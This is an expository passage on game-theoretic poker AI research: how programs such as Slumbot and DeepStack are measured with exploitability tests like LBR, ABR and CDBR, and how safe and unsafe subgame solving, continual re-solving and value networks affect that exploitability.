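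The bets LBR is allowed to use can also decide whether it wins or loses. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which LBR's result against one fixed strategy ranged from a loss of 867 mbb/g to a win of 46 mbb/g, depending on the allowed bets.

A large win for LBR is therefore strong evidence that a program is exploitable, but a loss is not evidence that the program is close to equilibrium. LBR failed to beat DeepStack and the later ReBeL, which both search, so this caveat applies to them. It also applies to programs that do not search. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) trained a policy network that plays without search and chooses its bets from a continuous range. Over 900,000 hands, the network roughly tied with Slumbot, winning 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/g. LBR lost to it by 1,623 ±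 159 mbb/g.

Kubíček and colleagues gave LBR only the pot-sized bet and all-in, and made it wait until the third round, so that loss may look more impressive than it is beside the thousands of mbb/g that LBR won from Slumbot in 2016. With the same options, LBR had lost to Full Cards, but it beat Full Cards heavily with other bet sizes. The network has no short list of bets, so it may not share Full Cards' weakness to other sizes. Testing it against LBR with a wider choice of bets would be more informative.

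### A learned best response

To find weaknesses that LBR misses, an opponent needs a better estimate of what will happen later in the hand. Timbers and colleagues used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) to get one. This method can search for the best way to play against the program because the program's strategy is fixed. They call the result an approximate best response (ABR).

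ABR keeps LBR's exact calculation of the range, but looks further ahead and replaces the assumption about checks and calls with a neural network. Before each action, it simulates many continuations of the hand:

1. It draws one of the program's possible hands at random, using the exact range.
2. It plays the hand forward, taking the program's actions from the program's own strategy. For its own actions, it favours those that have done well so far or that the network recommends, while still trying neglected ones.
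3. When it reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value, and ABR uses this estimate to update the earlier choices.

ABR then bases its action on how often the simulations chose each option. It trains the network on the results of complete hands, so the network's estimates gradually adapt to the program under test. Each experiment required a lot of computing power, with about 128 of Google's AI chips playing the hands and four more training the network.

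Timbers and colleagues checked ABR against simple players whose exploitability they knew or could estimate. Against a player who acts at random in limit hold'em, ABR won about 90% as much as an exact best response, compared with 65% for LBR. In no-limit hold'em, ABR won 47.9 big blinds per hand from a player who calls half the time and otherwise raises. LBR's best result against that kind of player had been 24.4.

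Timbers and colleagues then tested ABR on Slumbot, limiting ABR to folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in. ABR won 1,259 mbb/g, far less than the 4,020 mbb/g that LBR had won in 2016. However, ABR played a reconstruction of the 2016 Slumbot rather than the original. Jackson supplied the stored data for the reconstruction and suggested a configuration to run with newer code.

### Continual depth-limited best response

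Milec and colleagues later received the version of Slumbot that Timbers and colleagues had used, and Jackson confirmed that it differed from the one in the original LBR test. They tested it with LBR and their own method, continual depth-limited best response (CDBR). Like ABR, both methods could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. CDBR won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/g and LBR won 1,388 ± 150. Making LBR wait for two rounds no longer helped.

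ABR's 1,259 mbb/g therefore does not show that Slumbot was hard to exploit. Nor does it show that ABR improved on LBR in this case, because the two results are too close to rank, especially as Timbers and colleagues gave no confidence interval. CDBR clearly did better than LBR, and the lower end of its confidence interval is more than twice the loss from always folding. Because Slumbot's abstraction almost always includes the pot-sized bet and all-in, these tests mainly reveal errors in how it groups hands, and little about how it handles unfamiliar bets.

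CDBR looks a limited number of actions ahead. Within that limit, it keeps the program's known strategy fixed and finds the most profitable reply. Past that limit, it uses a value function to estimate what each hand is worth if both players follow an equilibrium from there on. As play continues, CDBR keeps its earlier choices and solves the next part of the game in the same way. It can use the same value function against every opponent, whereas ABR has to train a new network for each.

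CDBR assumes equilibrium play for the rest of the hand, which is more cautious than LBR's assumption that everyone will check or call. Unlike LBR, CDBR is guaranteed to do at least as well as the value of the game if its value function is exact, so it cannot lose on average over both seats.

Looking further ahead usually helps CDBR. With a lookahead of one action, it won 74.4% as much as an exact best response against a random player in Leduc hold'em. It won 96% as much with three actions and 97.1% with five, while ABR won 98%. But Milec and colleagues found that a longer lookahead can reduce the winnings. It may lead CDBR to exploit an early mistake that a shorter lookahead would not have reached, and so steer play away from a part of the game where the program would have made a bigger one.

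The equilibrium assumption limits what CDBR can detect. If a program plays well for the next few actions and then makes a serious mistake, CDBR does not plan for the mistake until it comes within range, and by then an earlier action may have made it impossible to reach. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) addresses this by also using the opponent's known strategy beyond the lookahead. In poker and Battleship, this method more than doubled the winnings against opponents whose mistakes came beyond the earlier methods' lookahead. CDBR's 1,774 mbb/g could therefore be well below Slumbot's true exploitability.

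Slumbot loses much less to strong opponents that do not tailor their play to it. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, report a 2022 match in which their company's program, GTO Wizard AI, beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. GTO Wizard AI computes its strategy during play and does not adapt to its opponent. Slumbot's loss was heavy by the standards of the old competition, but only about a ninth of what it lost to CDBR, which had full knowledge of its strategy. The two tests may have used different versions of Slumbot.

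## Solving a subgame during play: exact measurements in small hold'em games

Brown and Sandholm tested the same blueprints with and without search in shortened versions of no-limit hold'em, which stop after the flop or the turn and are small enough to measure exploitability exactly. Search removed about four fifths of the blueprint's exploitability with the best method they tried, but with the most obvious method it once made the program almost ten times as exploitable. The results differ because the methods make different assumptions about the opponent when setting up the subgame.

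### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm explain the problem with a game they call Coin Toss. A coin lands Heads or Tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can either sell the coin or choose Play. Selling gains player 1 an average of 0.50 if the coin landed Heads and loses an average of 0.50 if it landed Tails. If player 1 chooses Play, player 2 guesses how the coin landed, and player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player 2 may also forfeit, but player 1 then wins 1 whichever way the coin landed, so a sensible player 2 never forfeits.

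Suppose player 2 guesses Heads with probability p and Tails otherwise. On average, Play then gives player 1

- with Heads, −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p;
- with Tails, p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A best-responding player 1 compares each figure with the selling price and takes the better option. Averaged over the two sides of the coin, player 1 wins

½ · max(0.5, 1 − 2p) + ½ · max(−0.5, 2p − 1) = |p − ¼|.

Player 2 can reduce this to zero by guessing Heads a quarter of the time. No other strategy does better, because player 1 can always average zero by selling every coin. The value of the game is therefore zero, and player 2's exploitability is |p − ¼|.

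If the selling prices are swapped, so that Tails is the valuable side, the best p becomes ¾, even though the rules of the guessing stage stay the same. Player 2 cannot work out how to guess by looking at that stage alone, because the answer depends on what player 1 gave up to get there. In chess, by contrast, a player can find the best reply to the Queen's Gambit without knowing the best reply to the Sicilian Defense, as Brown and Sandholm note in *Safe and Nested Endgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, an earlier version of their paper.

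The blueprint in their example is deliberately poor. Player 2 guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time and forfeits the remaining quarter. Player 1 chooses Play three quarters of the time with Heads and half the time with Tails. Against player 2's strategy, Play is worth −½ + ¼ + ¼ = 0 to player 1 with Heads and ½ − ¼ + ¼ = ½ with Tails. Player 1's best response is to sell with Heads and play with Tails, which earns 0.50 either way, so player 2's exploitability is 0.50.

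### Unsafe solving

Unsafe solving assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. If player 1 did so, the probability of Heads after Play is ¾ / (¾ + ½) = 0.6 by Bayes' rule, and player 2's best reply is to guess Heads every time. But this search makes player 2 more exploitable, because player 1 can deviate from the blueprint by selling Heads and playing only Tails, which earns 0.50 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.75.

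A better blueprint might not have helped. In *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) proved that the method can fail even when the blueprint is an exact equilibrium and the program solves the subgame exactly. Their example is Rock-Paper-Scissors in which player 1 chooses first and player 2 chooses without seeing that move. If player 1 plays each move equally often, every reply earns player 2 zero on average, so "always Rock" is a correct solution of the subgame, even though it loses every game if player 1 switches to Paper.

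Small errors in the assumed range can do similar damage. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes a matching game in which the searching player should always choose heads if the opponent's chance of heads is above two thirds, and always tails if it is below. At exactly two thirds, the equilibrium, all choices are equally good, so the more accurate the assumed range is, the less it helps the solver decide how to play.

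Unsafe solving is still used in poker because the opponent has many decisions left in a poker subgame, whereas player 1 has none left in the Rock-Paper-Scissors example. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that the method gives low exploitability when the opponent could punish any bad strategy by changing play within the subgame, since the solver then has to guard against those changes anyway.

They applied the method to the last betting round of no-limit hold'em, against 2013 competition programs. In hands that reached that round, the searching version of their program did better than the version without search by 87 ± 50 mbb/g against Hyperborean and 29 ± 25 mbb/g against Slumbot. These are match results, so they are weak evidence about exploitability. Search was also not the only difference between the versions, because the one without search nearly always took its most probable action, while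 the searching one randomized on the last round.

### Resolving

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, found a way to re-solve a subgame without assuming how the opponent played earlier. Their method uses a counterfactual best-response value for each hand the opponent could hold at the start of the subgame. This value is what the opponent would win on average by deliberately reaching the subgame with that hand and then playing perfectly against the blueprint. The average is taken over the hands the program may hold, weighted by the probabilities of the deal and of the program's own earlier actions, but not of the opponent's.

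The program then builds and solves a gadget game:

1. Chance deals the hands in proportion to those same weights, again leaving out the opponent's earlier action probabilities.
2. The opponent looks at their hand and either stops, collecting its counterfactual best-response value, or enters the subgame.
3. If the opponent enters, play continues under the ordinary rules.

The program uses its own half of the solution in the real game and throws the opponent's half away.

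In Coin Toss, player 1 can stop and receive 0 with Heads or 0.50 with Tails. If player 2 always guessed Heads, player 1 would enter with Tails and win 1 instead of 0.50, so always guessing Heads no longer solves the game. Player 2 can make entering worth no more than stopping, because the blueprint already does so. Every solution must therefore do at least as well as the blueprint against each of the opponent's hands.

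The safety guarantee follows from this. A best response decides how to play the early part of the game by comparing what each path leads to. If no hand has become more valuable in the subgame, no path to it has become more profitable, so the program's exploitability cannot have risen. For approximate solutions, Burch and colleagues showed that exploitability rises by at most (N − 1)·ε_S + ε_R, where N is the number of information sets the opponent has at the start of the subgame, ε_S bounds the error in the stored values, and ε_R is the exploitability of the new strategy inside the gadget game.

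The proof assumes a two-player zero-sum game. With three or more players, value can pass between opponents without showing up in the gadget game. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, found that the standard gadget increased the most any player could gain by deviating, beyond a small tolerance, in 29% of updates in three-player Kuhn poker (an even smaller game than Leduc hold'em) and 2% in three-player Leduc. They proved a guarantee that holds under a condition the program can check after each solve. If the check fails, the program keeps the blueprint.

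Resolving ensures that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, but does not require it to be less exploitable. In Coin Toss, any strategy that guesses Heads at least half the time and Tails at least a quarter of the time is a solution. The blueprint is therefore a solution, even though it sometimes forfeits needlessly. Player 2's exploitability can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.50, depending on which solution the solver finds.

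Burch and colleagues wanted to save storage as well as improve strategies. A program can keep the opponent's values at the start of each subgame, discard its strategy for the subgame and rebuild it when needed. To test this, they took an almost exact equilibrium of Leduc hold'em, kept the first betting round and re-solved the second. With resolving, exploitability fell towards zero as the solver ran longer. With unsafe solving, it settled at about 0.080 chips per hand, in a game where each player antes one chip, and more computing time could not lower it because the solver was converging on the solution to the wrong problem.

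Burch and colleagues also started from a Leduc strategy that used card abstraction and had an exploitability of 0.382 chips per hand. Resolving reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29. With unsafe solving it was 0.39, which they say is close to the original figure only by coincidence. In matches against the original strategy, however, unsafe solving did better than resolving by about 0.004 chips per hand.

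### Max-margin solving

*Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games* (Moravčík et al., 2016) addresses the problem that resolving does not require the new strategy to improve on the old one. For each opposing hand, the paper defines a margin, the amount by which the new strategy lowers the opponent's counterfactual best-response value. Resolving only ensures that no margin is negative, while max-margin solving maximizes the smallest margin.

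Its gadget game subtracts each hand's old value from all the payoffs that follow that hand, and lets the opponent choose the starting hand. The opponent picks the hand with the smallest margin, so the program has to try to increase that margin.

In Coin Toss, the margins are 2p − 1 for Heads and 3/2 − 2p for Tails, and both equal 0.25 at p = 5/8. Selling Heads and playing Tails now earns player 1 an average of ½ · 0.50 + ½ · 0.25 = 0.375, down from 0.50. Exploitability never rises, and it must fall if every best response enters the subgame with some hand whose margin is positive, which is a slightly stronger guarantee than resolving gives.

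Still, 0.375 is worse than the 0.25 that resolving could have reached with p = ½, because max-margin solving improves against Heads even though player 1 would do better to sell a coin that landed Heads.

### Reach solving

Brown and Sandholm's reach method accounts for what the opponent passed up. Against the blueprint, player 1 gets 0 by choosing Play with Heads but would have gotten 0.50 by selling. They call this difference a gift. Player 2 can let the value of Play with Heads to player 1 rise by up to 0.50 without giving player 1 a reason to choose it over selling, and can use that leeway to defend against Tails.

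The method adds the gifts along the opponent's path to the payoff for stopping. In Coin Toss, this payoff becomes 0.50 for both sides of the coin, assuming the selling prices are fixed. Maximizing the smallest margin now gives p = ½ and an exploitability of 0.25. If player 2 only keeps the margins from going negative, as in resolving, any p from ¼ to ¾ is a solution, which now includes the optimum but also much worse strategies.

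| Player 2's strategy | p | Play with Heads | Play with Tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint (forfeits a quarter of the time) | ½ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Max-margin | 5/8 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Reach max-margin | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Optimum | ¼ | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

*Player 1's average winnings from Play, and player 2's exploitability.*

The program can give away too much if it overestimates a gift or counts the same gift twice. Suppose selling leads to a further subgame, and the program would search there too. Its improved play might cut the value of selling Heads from 0.50 to 0.25, making the gift smaller than it was under the blueprint. Or suppose a public coin flip after Play leads to one of two identical guessing stages. If the program changed its play in only one stage, it could let Heads be worth 1 more there, because player 1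 reaches that stage only half the time. But the program searches in whichever stage comes up, so if it gave away 1 in both, Play with Heads would be worth more than selling. It can safely give away only 0.50 in each.

To keep the guarantee, Brown and Sandholm use a lower bound on each gift and limit the total given away across subgames. If a best response enters the subgame with a given hand, exploitability then falls by at least that hand's margin multiplied by the probability that chance and the program's own actions lead there.

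### Estimated payoffs

All the safe methods above measure improvement against the blueprint, which is a poor standard when the blueprint is bad. In Coin Toss, resolving requires player 2 to keep the value of Play to at most 0 with Heads and 0.50 with Tails, whereas the optimal strategy allows 0.50 with Heads and −0.50 with Tails.

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) give an extreme case in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a blueprint that always plays Rock wins every game against Scissors. A safe replacement must do at least as well as the blueprint against each of the opponent's choices. Only always playing Rock meets this requirement, so the program stays as exploitable as it can be even though the safety guarantee holds.

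Brown and Sandholm instead set the stopping payoffs to an estimate of what each hand would be worth if the program's subgame strategies were as good as possible. In Coin Toss, the true values are 0.50 and −0.50, and with these p = ¼ is the only solution. If the estimates are 0.70 and −0.70, maximizing the smaller margin gives p = 0.15, with an exploitability of 0.10.

If no estimate is off by more than Δ, the max-margin version's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that any change to the subgame strategies could achieve. This bound does not guarantee safety, because with poor estimates the program may end up more exploitable than its blueprint.

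Value estimates can be good even when the blueprint is bad. In flop hold'em, an abstraction 0.02% of the full game's size produced a strategy for one seat that a best response could beat by 112 mbb/g. Yet the game's value in the abstraction was 35 mbb/g, close to the correct figure of about 37. Brown and Sandholm took their estimates from the opponent's best play within the abstraction.

They also allowed for errors in the estimates. Suppose the opponent has two hands with estimated values of 1 and 10. One strategy holds them to 0.99 and 9.99, and another to 1.01 and 0. A method that treats the estimates as exact limits must choose the first, even though the second exceeds a limit by only 0.01 and does far better against the other hand. Drawing each stopping payoff at random from a distribution around its estimate lets the solver make this trade.

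### Flop and turn hold'em

Brown and Sandholm's flop hold'em ends after the second betting round and their turn hold'em ends after the third. Players can choose from only a few bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm tested a small and a large version of flop hold'em. Without card abstraction, a complete strategy takes up 1.1 gigabytes in the small version, 4 gigabytes in the large version and 35 gigabytes in turn hold'em.

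The blueprints distinguished every hand until the last round, where they sorted the possible combinations of private and public cards (nearly 1.3 million in the flop games and 55 million in the turn game) into between 200 and 30,000 groups. The program searched once the last public cards were dealt, without grouping hands. Both players had the same bets available throughout, so the tests measure only the harm from grouping hands, which was also the larger problem Lisý and Bowling found in Hyperborean. Handling bets missing from the blueprint requires a further technique, which Libratus used.

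In these experiments, a tester can compute the exact exploitability of a program that searches by solving every subgame in advance and calculating a best response to the combined strategy. This works because the program solves each subgame separately, so it plays just as it would if it had solved them all before the match.

| Method | Small flop: 200 | 2,000 | 30,000 | Large flop: 200 | 2,000 | 30,000 | Turn: 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
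|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 88.7 | 37.4 | 9.1 | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 14.7 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 | 130.4 | 86.0 | 79.3 |
| Resolving | 60.2 | 17.8 | 5.4 | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 | 454.9 | 321.5 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin | 30.1 | 14.0 | 4.3 | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 427.6 | 299.6 | 234.4 |
| Reach max-margin | 29.9 | 13.9 | 4.1 | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 | 424.4 | 298.3 | 233.5 |
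| Estimated payoffs | 11.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 120.6 | 89.4 | 76.4 |
| Estimates, random payoffs and larger gifts | 9.6 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 | 113.3 | 83.2 | 70.7 |

*Exact exploitability in mbb/g, by number of card groups in the blueprint's last round.*

The combination in the last row reduced exploitability by 77% to 89% in all nine cases. Since the blueprint stayed the same, the reduction comes from search. Some of the remaining exploitability may be impossible for any of these methods to remove, because they don't change the blueprint's play in the earlier rounds.

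Search can also be compared with using a finer blueprint. In the large flop game, the program that searched from a blueprint with 200 groups had an exploitability of 49.1 mbb/g, while the blueprint with 30,000 groups had 41.4 mbb/g without search. Search thus reduced exploitability nearly as much as a 150-fold increase in the number of groups. In turn hold'em, search reduced it more than a 100-fold increase did. The blueprint with 20,000 groups had an exploitability of 345.5 mbb/g without search, about three times that of the program that searched from 200 groups.

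The methods with a full safety guarantee reduced exploitability much less. Resolving removed between 27% and 52% of the blueprint's exploitability, and reach max-margin removed between 32% and 66%. Using estimated payoffs alone, which gives up the guarantee, reduced exploitability more than the safe methods in every case but one. In the large flop game with 30,000 groups, it left exploitability at 30.1, compared with 18.8 for reach max-margin. Adding the random payoffs lowered the 30.1 to 10.5.

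The larger gifts in the last row also exceed what the theory allows. Dividing a gift among all 1,755 essentially different flops leaves little for each, and many subgames don't use their share. Brown and Sandholm therefore tried giving each subgame 1,755 times as much. This lowered exploitability in all the games in the table, but it isn't safe in general. In a separate flop test, scaling the gifts by about 1,000 worked best, and scaling by 100,000 was worse than using no gifts at all.

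Unsafe solving beat resolving and both max-margin methods in eight of the nine cases, often by a wide margin, and had the lowest exploitability of all in two of the small flop games. The exception was the large flop game with 30,000 groups, where it raised exploitability from the blueprint's 41.4 to 396.8, which is higher than that of the 200-group blueprint without search. The size of the abstraction doesn't explain this, since unsafe solving reached an exploitability of 0.6 in the small game with the same number of groups.

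Brown and Sandholm present this result as an example of the method's variability. The indifference in the Rock-Paper-Scissors example probably contributes to it. Many replies look almost equally good against a nearly correct range, so the solver's calculation does little to favor one that would also withstand a different range.

### Which solution of the gadget game?

In Coin Toss, resolving left player 2 with a set of solutions, some twice as exploitable as others. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm studied this problem in general. In a gadget game, the opponent may always prefer to stop with certain hands. The program's replies to those hands then don't affect the result of the gadget game, so the solver can leave them poor. In the real game, the opponent cannot stop, and a strong one may well reach the subgame with those hands.

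They fix this by requiring the opponent to make each choice at the start of the gadget game with at least a small probability, so every hand enters occasionally. They then take the limit as that minimum shrinks to zero, and call the result a gadget game sequential equilibrium. It still solves the original gadget game, so the safety guarantee holds, but the program must now reply sensibly to hands that would otherwise never enter.

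The minimum probabilities need not be equal for all hands. Kubíček and colleagues recommend making them proportional to how often the blueprint's opponent would reach the subgame with each hand. Unsafe solving relies entirely on this information, whereas here it is used only to choose among strategies that are already safe.

The information can still be misleading. In Coin Toss, the blueprint mistakenly has player 1 choose Play more often with Heads. Weighting the hands accordingly makes player 2 guess Heads as often as safety permits (p = ¾). This removes the forfeits but leaves exploitability at 0.50, the highest value in the safe range.

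Kubíček and colleagues tested the weighting in Leduc hold'em, the card game Goofspiel and Liar's dice, using random blueprints and blueprints taken from various stages of CFR. It often lowered the exploitability of the re-solved strategy, in some cases by more than half compared with ordinary CFR on the same gadget game. They found no reason to leave it out, though a solver needs more iterations to converge fully with it.

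Their results also change the ranking of the older methods. Every max-margin solution is also a resolving solution, and researchers had generally considered max-margin the better choice. It often was without the weighting, but resolving did better in Leduc when the weighting was used. Coin Toss illustrates why. Max-margin measures improvement relative to a poor blueprint, so it rules out p = ½ and selects a more exploitable strategy.

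Unsafe solving did well in these games when the blueprint was poor and got relatively worse as the blueprint improved, which fits the failure in the large flop game. Where unsafe solving did well, resolving with the blueprint's weights did about as well, and it kept the guarantee. Kubíček and colleagues have not yet tested this method in full Texas hold'em, where a program may have to search several times in one hand and stop each search before the end of the game.

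## DeepStack: re-solving at every decision

DeepStack plays full no-limit hold'em with stacks of 200 big blinds and searches every time it has to act. The re-solving methods in the previous section use a blueprint to get the values that constrain the new strategy. DeepStack has no blueprint, so it takes those values from its own previous search. Moravčík and colleagues call this procedure continual re-solving.

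### Two lists and three rules

Between decisions, DeepStack keeps two lists, each with one number for every possible two-card hand. The first is its own range. The second contains the opponent's counterfactual values, which are what the opponent could expect to win with each hand after deliberately playing to reach this point. The two lists provide what the gadget game requires, and the counterfactual values serve as the opponent's payoffs for stopping.

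At the start of a hand, DeepStack's range gives every hand equal probability, and the second list contains the value of being dealt each hand, which comes from a search at the start of the game. On each of its turns, DeepStack does the following:

1. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the actual cards, pot and bets, and solves the gadget game for that tree.
2. It looks up the solution's action probabilities for the hand it really holds and draws an action from them.
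3. It updates the two lists and discards the strategy, including the part that covers later decisions.

Three rules govern the updates:

- After its own action, DeepStack updates its range by Bayes' rule and replaces the opponent's values with those the search found for that action.
- After new public cards, it removes the hands that have become impossible from its range and replaces the opponent's values with those the search found for these cards.
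- After the opponent's action, it changes neither list.

Because of the first rule, DeepStack must work out a strategy for every hand it might hold. It can't update its range without calculating how often it would have bet with the hands it doesn't have.

### Why the opponent's bet needs no translation

Under the third rule, DeepStack does not need to infer the opponent's range from a bet, even though a large bet usually gives some information about the bettor's cards, because the gadget game already guards against whichever hands the opponent chooses to enter with. DeepStack's own range also cannot change, because the opponent's action gives no information about how DeepStack has played.

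The opponent's values remain usable because each one measures the best the opponent can do with that hand. Suppose the last search found that a certain hand is worth 40 chips to the opponent if they bet the pot and 25 if they check, so its listed value is 40. The opponent then bets 70% of the pot, a size that was not in the tree. DeepStack builds a new tree starting from this exact bet and sets the payoff for stopping with that hand at 40. If the new strategy limits the hand to 40 chips or less, the opponent gains nothing by making the unusual bet instead of a pot-sized one. Moravčík and colleagues proved that keeping every hand within its limit this way does not increase exploitability.

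Unlike a program that relies on action translation, DeepStack always uses the actual amount needed to call. It can still go wrong if the earlier tree left out the opponent's best bet. For example, if betting 70% of the pot is worth 45 chips to a hand against the best defence, no strategy can hold that hand to 40. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, describe this as the only remaining source of error from unfamiliar bets and consider it minor if the tree contains a few good bet sizes.

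Public cards do not cause the same difficulty. Schmid explains that DeepStack's tree always extends at least to the start of the next round, so the search has already computed values for every card that could be dealt.

### The value networks

A search from the first decision to the end of the hand would be as large as the whole game. In the first two betting rounds, DeepStack therefore stops searching at the start of the next round and uses a value network to estimate the value of the remaining play. In the last two rounds, it searches to the end of the hand.

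In poker, the value of each hand depends on both players' ranges, whereas a chess program can give a position a single value. CFR changes those ranges with every iteration, so DeepStack has to query the network again in each iteration, at every point where the tree stops.

The network receives the pot size, the public cards and both players' ranges, and estimates the value of each possible hand for each player as a fraction of the pot. To simplify learning, the developers sorted the hands into 1,000 groups for the network to work with. This form of card abstraction affects only the estimates at the edge of the tree, and DeepStack still distinguishes individual hands when it chooses an action. DeepStack also groups hands when it searches ahead from the third round into the fourth, where it doesn't use a network.

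The two players' values should add up to zero because one player's winnings are the other's losses, but a network's estimates may not. To correct them, DeepStack averages each player's values over that player's range, adds the two averages, and subtracts half the sum from every value for both players. For example, if the averages are 0.12 and −0.08 of the pot, their sum is 0.04, so DeepStack subtracts 0.02 from every value and the averages become 0.10 and −0.10.

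Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks on the solutions to random poker situations, starting with the later round:

- For the turn network, they solved 10 million situations with 1,000 iterations of CFR+ each, allowing only folding, calling, pot-sized bets and all-in. This took more than 175 years of processor-core time, spread over 6,144 cores.
- For the flop network, they solved one million situations, using the finished turn network to end each search early. This took half a year of graphics-processor time, spread over 20 processors.
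- A third network speeds up play before the flop. Its 10 million training examples came from averaging the flop network's estimates over all 22,100 possible flops.

Each situation needed a range for each player. To generate one, the program split the hands into a weaker and a stronger half, divided the probability between the halves at random, and repeated this within each half until every hand had its share. The developers wanted to cover both plausible ranges and the strange ones that CFR may pass through on the way to a solution. ReBeL's developers later criticized this reliance on random situations.

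The flop network's average error was 0.008 of the pot on its training examples but 0.034 on new ones. The turn network, trained on ten times as many examples, had errors of 0.016 and 0.026 respectively. These figures use the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squaring them would. Some of the measured error may be harmless, because a situation can have several equilibria with different values for individual hands, and the network may have predicted the values from a different equilibrium than the one the solver found.

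The flop network's larger gap suggests that it had too few examples. In *OpenHoldem* (2020), Li, Xu and colleagues built their own version of DeepStack and found that its flop network overfitted severely with a small training set. Increasing the set from one million situations to three million reduced the overfitting and made the program stronger. The network's errors matter for exploitability because the search uses its estimates as if they were correct. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) notes that wrong predictions could lead to a highly exploitable strategy.

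### The exploitability theorem

Moravčík and colleagues proved a bound on the exploitability of continual re-solving. If the value estimates have an error below ε and every search runs for T iterations of CFR, then

exploitability < k₁·ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. To measure ε, they add up the errors over all the hands a player may hold, comparing the estimates with whichever equilibrium fits them best.

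The first term is the exploitability due to inaccurate value estimates, and a longer search cannot reduce it. The second is the exploitability due to stopping CFR before it has converged. With perfect estimates and unlimited computation, both terms go to zero and DeepStack plays an equilibrium strategy.

A more detailed version of the theorem shows how errors accumulate. The initial search adds at most k/√T + jε to exploitability, where k and j are again constants. Each later search adds at most k/√T for incomplete convergence and 2jε for inaccurate values, which affect both the edge of the new tree and the opponent's values carried over from the previous search. After d further searches, the total is at most

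(d + 1)·k/√T + (2d + 1)·j·ε.

The bound therefore grows with the number of searches in a hand. In the proof, j is the number of subgames at the edge of the tree. This number is very large in hold'em, which has 22,100 possible flops. Moravčík and colleagues give no numerical bound for the full game. The theorem shows that better estimates and longer searches lead towards equilibrium, but it does not show how close DeepStack comes to it.

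Schmid tested this in Leduc hold'em and a small pursuit game, where he could calculate exploitability exactly. The program looked only one step ahead and took its value estimates from short runs of CFR. Exploitability fell with more search iterations until it reached a floor. Better value estimates lowered the floor, as the theorem predicts.

### Where DeepStack departs from the theorem

The theorem requires a tree that contains every legal bet. DeepStack's tree contains only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and all-in, which cuts the search to about 10 million decision points. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds with this restriction.

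They estimated the error from considering fewer bet sizes in 100 random situations from the last round. They first solved each situation with nine bet sizes and 4,000 iterations as a reference, then ran 1,000 iterations with shorter lists and added up the errors in the hands' values. With only the pot-sized bet and all-in, the total error was 26 mbb/g, compared with 18 for the full list, and the tree was a ninth of the size. With only a half-pot bet and all-in, the error was 58. Adding the half-pot bet to the pot-sized bet and all-in increased the error from 26 to 41, another case in which a finer abstraction gave a worse result.

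The second departure concerns the opponent's range. The solver may need many iterations to work out which hands the opponent would enter the gadget game with, so DeepStack speeds this up with an estimate from its previous search. It does this for its first action in each round, when the tree is largest. There are two versions:

- If the opponent has already acted in the round, DeepStack draws the opponent's hand from a mixture that gives the estimated range 90% of the weight and spreads the rest evenly. The opponent may still stop with any hand, so the guarantee survives.
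- If DeepStack acts first, it forces the opponent to enter 90% of the time, with a hand drawn from the estimated range. The opponent is free to stop only in the remaining 10%.

The second version loses the guarantee if the estimate is wrong. It partly returns to unsafe solving, whose results in Brown and Sandholm's small games varied so much that the risk is hard to judge without measuring it.

DeepStack's proof also assumes that the program carries forward what the opponent would win with a best response to its strategy, but DeepStack stores what the opponent wins in the solver's self-play. In preliminary tests on smaller games, self-play values generally gave less exploitable strategies. Moravčík and colleagues suggest that two errors may offset each other, because an imperfect search gives a best-responding opponent slightly too much, while self-play values set slightly stricter limits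 for the next search.

### Results against local best response

Because of these departures, DeepStack's exploitability could only be assessed by experiment, so Moravčík and colleagues tested it with LBR. The table compares the results with those for Act1 and Full Cards. Act1 lost the least of the three competition programs in every setting. Full Cards distinguishes all hands but translates bets and does not search.

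| LBR's options | Act1 | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call only, all rounds | 407 ± 47 | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
| Pot-sized bet and all-in, last two rounds | 2,597 ± 140 | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
| 56 bets, last two rounds | 3,302 ± 122 | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bets on the flop, then fold and call only | 847 ± 78 | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

*LBR's winnings in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals. In the last three settings, LBR always called before its first listed round. Full Cards played with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200.*

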